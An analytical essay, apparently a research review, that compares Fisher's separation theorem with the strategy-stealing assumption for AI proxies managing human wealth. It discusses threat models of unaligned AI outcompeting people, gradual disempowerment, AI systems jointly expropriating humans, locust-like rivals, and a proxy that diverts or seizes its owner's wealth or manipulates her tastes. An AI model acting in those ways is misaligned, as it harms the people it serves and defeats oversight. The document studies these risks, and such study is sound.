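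This problem can arise even if the AI is obedient and has no rivals. Hubinger therefore separates two questions that he had earlier treated as one: whether an AI can match the strategies of other agents, and whether copies of the same AI would serve different aims equally well. He thinks the answers will mostly agree if early advanced AI systems are similar, which he expects because copying a system is easier than designing a new one.

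In the comparison with Fisher, the second question matters most when the user wants to spend what the AI has gathered. The castaways can all exchange this year's wheat for next year's at the same rate, whatever their tastes. But if people also rely on AI to turn money into what they want, and AI does this badly for aims that are hard to measure, the same fortune will be worth less to people with those aims.

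One commenter noted that the 2019 measure can show a bias where there is none. For example, someone who wanted a perpetual motion machine would gain nothing even from a perfectly neutral AI, because no AI can build one, yet the measure would show a bias. The 2020 version can avoid this by leaving out aims for which a large proportion of plans do equally well.

Another commenter asked why people couldn't tell the AI to hold back on the aims it understood until it had worked out the rest. This might help someone in Pichai's position, provided his competitors also held back. The same commenter doubted that anyone can cleanly separate an AI's ability to pursue goals from the goals. Carlsmith has a similar doubt, although he says that critics of the separation need to offer a workable alternative. Fisher's theorem doesn't face this difficulty, because Crusoe's field yields the same harvest from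 64 sacks of seed whoever owns it, whereas an AI's abilities may depend on the aim it is given.

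## Where an AI proxy's situation departs from the theorem

Fisher's manager can ignore the owner's wishes because markets let the owner rearrange the proceeds afterwards. People who rely on AI proxies would lack some of these markets, and they might face rivals who ignore the markets that do exist.

### Saving for the far future

The theorem lets the owner decide how much to save, but an owner who wants long-run influence can lose it by saving too little, however well her proxy invests. In Christiano's example, people start with 99 per cent of resources and an unaligned AI has the other 1 per cent. If people put only a tenth of their share towards the long-run future and the AI puts in all of its share, people contribute 9.9 per cent of total resources and the AI contributes 1 per cent. The AI then ends up with about 9 per cent of the long-run future.

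Christiano accepts that an AI that cares more about the long run may gain in this way, but he regards the gain as a one-time advantage. If both sides then earn the same return and reinvest all of it, their shares stay at 91 and 9 per cent. People also got something they wanted in exchange for the other 89 units.

Wei Dai called this reply "too glib" because people might, on reflection, wish they had given the far future much more weight, and even a single loss could then deprive them of a large part of what the universe had to offer. Christiano answered that he does worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-run future, particularly that some would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. He said this probably belonged on his list of ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail.

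Whether the loss happens only once also depends on how people save. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) describes an economy in which machines can do all the work. At present, extra capital earns less and less because there are too few workers to use it, which limits how far the biggest savers can pull ahead. If capital no longer needed workers, this limit would disappear. Suppose all capital earns 30 per cent a year, and the AI reinvests its whole return while people reinvest half of theirs. The AI overtakes them in the 38th year, although by then people are about 200 times richer than when they started.

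People who spend half of their return every year never spend their capital, yet the present value of everything they will spend equals their entire wealth. In effect, they have set nothing aside for the long run. Christiano's reply works for people who put away a tenth and leave it alone, but not for these people, so a proxy has to know which kind of owner it has.

While people hold most of the power, they could also pass a law requiring the AI to spend a minimum fraction of its wealth each year. Trammell and Patel suggest such a rule for rich individuals, like the one that requires American foundations to spend 5 per cent. To keep the shares constant, the AI's minimum would have to be much higher, at 15 per cent a year, and somebody would have to enforce it.

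How much risk the proxy should take depends on whether the owner wants wealth or a large share of the total. Suppose an investment doubles or loses 60 per cent each year, with equal chances. A proxy that put everything into it would gain 20 per cent a year on average, but after one good year and one bad one it would have lost 20 per cent. The Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth, says to invest a third and keep the rest in cash. The owner would then be up about 7 per cent after the same two years. According to Trammell and Patel, if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. But they advise someone who starts far behind and cares about her rank to take unusually large risks, because she has no other hope of catching up, even though she will probably go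 bust.

### Living in the meantime

An owner can't consume a share of the far future now, and she can't easily borrow against it either, because lenders want repayment fairly soon and collateral they can seize.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers whether AI could push pay below what a worker needs to live on. If it did, people would lose their income and their main means of borrowing at the same time. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, because they have borrowed against future pay, and that 42 per cent own no shares. A proxy for someone in this position would have little to invest and would first need to find her an income.

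For an owner with some capital, the proxy mainly needs to know how much cash she will want and when. Suppose she has $100,000 and needs $20,000 at the end of each year for five years. The proxy can buy a fund that returns 30 per cent a year and allows withdrawals at any time, or a stake in a private firm that returns 60 per cent a year but pays nothing until the end of the fifth year. If she could borrow at 30 per cent, the proxy should put everything into the firm. Since she can't borrow, it should put about $48,700 into the fund to cover her five withdrawals, and the rest into the firm. After five years, her stake in the firm will be worth about $538,000. With the same split, an owner who needs $30,000 a year would run short in the third year.

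The best investment may also depend on how rich the owner is. Trammell and Patel expect rich people to keep earning higher returns, because some investments have fixed costs and many fast-growing firms sell shares only to large private investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Small savers could overcome these barriers by pooling their money, and AI might make pooling cheaper or help outsiders judge what a private firm is worth, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap in returns will disappear.

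### Losing legal or political standing

An owner can insure her house against fire, but not against the collapse of the courts, because she would need the courts to enforce the policy. Nor can she buy insurance that would restore her effective vote if she lost it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this kind of protection even if no AI ever tried to seize power. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers receive about 60 per cent of its income. Governments depend on taxpayers, and on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI replaced people in all these roles, people might still vote, but a government that ignored them would have much less to lose.

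The argument's main historical evidence is the "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and give less attention to everyone else. This supports the argument, but it doesn't show how far the process could go, because even these governments have needed people to staff their armies and offices.

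Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, like the people who became 200 times richer but fell behind the AI. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. A proxy that judged success only by its owner's wealth would count the relative case as a success.

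Wealth might buy back some political influence, but if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

Obedient proxies could make matters worse. Each owner may gain by investing in companies that replace workers, and one person's money has almost no effect on politics, but everyone's money combined could weaken all of them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this can happen even when each AI system does what its user asked.

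*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for taking continued progress in AI for granted. If progress stopped while firms and governments still needed people, people would keep much of their influence. For a proxy, the danger that people lose influence is then, like the rice grower's dry year, a risk that nobody will insure.

### Whether property rights would protect people

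Barnett (2024), in *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, is more optimistic. He imagines AI systems that own property and work for wages, while people live on their capital and on government welfare, much as retired people do now. He doesn't think the AI systems would need to share people's goals, because they would have their own reasons not to take people's property. They would have inherited human laws and customs, and would rely on stable law to make long-term plans. They would also expect newer systems to make them obsolete, so they wouldn't want it to become customary to take property from those who are obsolete.

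A commenter objected that an AI that could get away with theft would have no reason to hold back, since its theft would hardly affect the custom. Barnett replied that ordinary laws would deal with lone thieves, and that many AI systems would have to act together to take everything people own, and they would think about the precedent. This answers the commenter, but it doesn't rule out AI systems agreeing to rob only humans.

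In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi asks why the other American states don't take Alaskans' property, although they could easily defeat Alaska in a war. He thinks the main reason is that total expropriation destroys trust in property and so wrecks the economy. His example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when economic activity collapsed as the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade.

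But the Bolsheviks attacked property in general, whereas AI systems might respect one another's property while taking people's. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that humans did not respect the property of dodos, or even that of people from other cultures. Barnett answers that animals can't make contracts and share no legal system with us. That answer covers dodos but not people from other cultures, who could trade and make agreements.

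In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi discusses the British settlers and the Tasmanians, as well as partial expropriation. Partial expropriation may be the harder case for him, because a 90 per cent tax on human owners could leave contracts between AI systems as secure as before.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then make many small trades, and each side would have more to gain from peace than from violence. Salib and Goldstein don't claim that this would prevent every conflict, and the proposal depends on people still having something to offer.

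People could also lose their wealth without anyone taking it. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, someone who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that the human share of capital would probably fall to roughly nothing, because new kinds of capital would appear quickly and AI systems would know more about which were valuable. A good proxy is a strong answer to this, since it would know as much as the other AI systems and would invest for its owner. It would help much less with the commenter's other worry, that governments will stop needing people.

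### Goods and means that an owner won't trade

A proxy may be able to copy a rival's plan, but the plan may carry a risk that matters to the proxy's owner and not to the rival. Suppose an unaligned AI can gain half of some new resource safely, or 60 per cent by a method that has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone nearby. If it doesn't care about those people, it will take the 60 per cent. A proxy could do the same, but its owner might reasonably prefer the safe 50 per cent. Carlsmith gives the need to protect frail biological humans as one way good values could be at a disadvantage.

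He lists several others. A rival may be willing to lie and steal, or to follow a strategy that involves suffering or tyranny. It may not care whether its successors keep its values, and so can skip the work of making sure they do. Its values may be easier to spread by persuasion, or it may act while others stop to think.

Carlsmith admits that he is free to choose the rival that best makes his point, which he calls "a little cheat-sy". Real rivals might have scruples and weaknesses too. Even if they don't, someone who refuses the forbidden plan loses only its advantage over the alternative, which is 10 percentage points in the example. People with most of the power might also be able to ban the dangerous method for everyone, so that nobody would gain by using it.

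Self-government is harder to protect with this kind of rule. A proxy could make its owner rich and run her affairs so well that she has no decisions left to make. She may like that, or she may prefer to be poorer and in charge. Money doesn't replace the control she loses, just as it doesn't replace working the land together for the family that wants to do so.

An owner may also care about how her tastes change. Fisher's theorem holds for any tastes, so it gives a manager no reason to object if something alters them. Suppose a proxy persuades its owner to want less this year and invests what she would have spent. She will be richer next year and may well be pleased, but if she had known the plan beforehand, she might have called it manipulation. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this on a larger scale. They expect AI to become much better at finding what holds people's attention, and they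 expect many of people's friends, advisers and therapists to be AIs.

The proxy could avoid the problem by not influencing its owner's opinions, but it has to talk to her to learn what she wants, and that may influence them. She would have to tell it which kinds of influence she accepts.

### Rivals large enough to bargain

Each castaway was too small to affect the interest rate, but an AI system that invested for a hundred million people would be large enough to affect it. If all its copies decided to buy the same shares on the same day, the price would rise before most of them could buy. People could reduce this problem by using several competing systems, though a system that pools small savers' money has to be large to be useful.

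Powerful groups can also gain by threatening each other, and then what they own is a poor guide to what they will get. Suppose people own 80 units and an AI owns 20. A war would destroy 40 units and leave each side with half of the remaining 60. Since war would leave the AI with 30 units, it can demand at least 10 of people's units for keeping the peace. Barnett argues that war is usually wasteful and that well-informed rivals should prefer a compromise. He is right about this case, since both sides can do better with a deal. But people still lose at least 10 units, and a proxy that had spent some of their wealth on defence might have saved them more than it cost.

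Trammell and Patel think the power to destroy could also help ordinary people. People no longer needed for production might keep a say in how laws are written because they could do serious damage if ignored. The commenter who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* was unconvinced, arguing that engineered diseases threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. The commenter added that a threatened state would have a reason to keep its human population small and closely guarded.

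The hardest rival to copy in Carlsmith's talk has what he calls "locust-like" values. It wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and has no other use for them. Suppose a proxy and a rival compete for ten galaxies, each with 100 units of resources. Burning 30 units in each galaxy makes a settler slightly faster. If both burn or neither does, they get five galaxies each, but if only one burns, it gets all ten.

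| | Proxy's owner keeps | Rival has left to use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither burns | 500 units | 500 units |
| Only the rival burns | Nothing | 700 units |
| Both burn | 350 units | 350 units |

If the rival wants to make paperclips, both sides would like to agree not to burn anything, and they may manage it if each can check the other's actions. A locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn resources. The proxy can still copy the locust and save 350 units for its owner. But if a settler had to burn 90 units in each galaxy to keep up, she would have only 50 left. The more closely the proxy matches the locust, the less its owner has left to use.

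Carlsmith also doubts that anyone can rank competitors on a single scale. A shark, for example, beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If influence also depends on the setting, the proxy has to know where its owner will need it, whereas $1,000 is worth more than $900 wherever she spends it.

How much this matters depends partly on whether settlers in space can defend what they hold. A commenter thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about war in space. He thinks the best futures would probably require people to stop locust-like rivals from arising or growing, but warns that the power to do this could lead to tyranny or stagnation. He also thinks a world of locusts might not be worthless, since they would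 have to be highly intelligent and might be conscious.

The commenter raised two other dangers. A group with few resources might be able to trigger "vacuum decay", a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached, unless someone policed all of space. There might also be a race to launch space probes, which would disadvantage people who want time to reflect. A proxy could avoid this disadvantage by launching probes at once and sending them instructions later, but only if its owner didn't object to the launch itself and the instructions could still reach the probes.

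### A manager who may not obey

A proxy may also have aims of its own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies when it makes sense to delegate to an agent whose aims are uncertain. The owner has to weigh how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its aims are to hers, and its "reach" (the range of actions open to it).

An owner can trust an agent with every possible decision only under very strict conditions. If they share the same aims, then whenever the owner learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least $t$, she must come to expect at least $t$ too. If their aims may differ, she must come to agree with how the agent ranks every pair of options once she learns what it believes and wants.

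The owner can delegate a narrower set of decisions to a much less perfect agent. Suppose she will have the chance to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and she thinks rain has an even chance. The agent will estimate the chance at either 60 or 40 per cent, but she believes it is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if the estimate is 60 and stay dry if it is 40. If the ticket costs 90 cents and the estimate is 60 per cent, the agent would refuse to buy, though she would want to if she knew the estimate. She should still let the agent decide, because at any price she expects to do at least as well with its choice as with the one she would make without its estimate.

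The theorem covers only a narrow set of the decisions a proxy might make without knowing its owner's preferences. If the proxy only chooses among investments that have market prices, it has to agree with its owner that more wealth is better, but they can disagree about almost everything else. Its aims still matter if it can take the wealth for itself. Suppose a human manager earns 5 per cent a year, while an AI earns 10 per cent and diverts two percentage points of that to its own ends. On average, the owner does better with the AI if the chance that it takes everything is below about 2.8 per cent a year. But even at 2 per cent a year, she has about a one in three chance of losing everything within twenty years.

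She can reduce this danger by limiting what the proxy may do, for example by letting it buy only listed shares. But those limits also make it less able to compete, and Christiano's argument requires a proxy that can match whatever an unaligned AI does, which may include negotiating, lobbying and organizing a defence. Herrmann and colleagues warn that an agent with greater reach also faces different decisions, and may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation.

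Close supervision has a similar drawback. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on it to lose business to companies that don't, and they doubt people could follow work done so fast and on such a scale. Herrmann and colleagues' results also assume an agent with consistent beliefs and aims. They acknowledge that real AI systems may lack this consistency, which would make it harder to decide when to trust those systems.

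### What a proxy would have to learn

A proxy in this position needs to know more than Fisher's manager, who needs only a list of prices. Most of what the proxy needs to know falls into four categories.

| What the proxy has to learn | Why it can't rely on prices | Example of a useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash needs | The owner can't borrow against the far future | "$20,000 a year, and a year's spending in reserve" |
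| Exposure to particular events | Nobody sells insurance against them | "My job, my house and my only passport are all in one country" |
| Goods that money can't replace | She can't buy them back later | "I want to keep the right to dismiss you" |
| Forbidden means | She can't undo them later, or objects to them whatever they earn | "Don't lie for me, and don't risk anyone's life" |

Learning all this is a much smaller task than learning everything she values. The proxy doesn't need to know whether she will eventually spend her wealth on her grandchildren, a cathedral or a new kind of music, unless that affects which assets she should hold in the meantime, as it did for the anti-smoking charity. It can learn much of what it needs about cash and exposure from bank records and a few questions, and rough answers are often enough. An owner who is rich enough may never run short of cash.

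The other two headings depend much more on her values. No list of forbidden means will cover every method a very capable AI might think of, so the proxy has to judge what she would say about new ones. It also has to judge how much wealth she would give up for her safety or independence, at least when a plan puts them at risk. Greater wealth doesn't remove these questions, and a proxy that can do more will face more of them.

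Christiano's exchange with Dai shows how much an AI may need to understand to carry out even a modest request. Another commenter, Issa Rice, listed six things that "short-term preferences" might mean. Christiano replied that he meant preferences about the near future, and about the AI's next action rather than a distant goal. The proxy therefore doesn't have to work out what its owner ultimately wants. But Christiano also wants the AI to keep her in control, and he notes that she may be unable to tell whether she is. The AI therefore has to act on the preferences she would have on reflection. Christiano expects it to be right about them on average if it understands people well enough to follow his argument with Dai.
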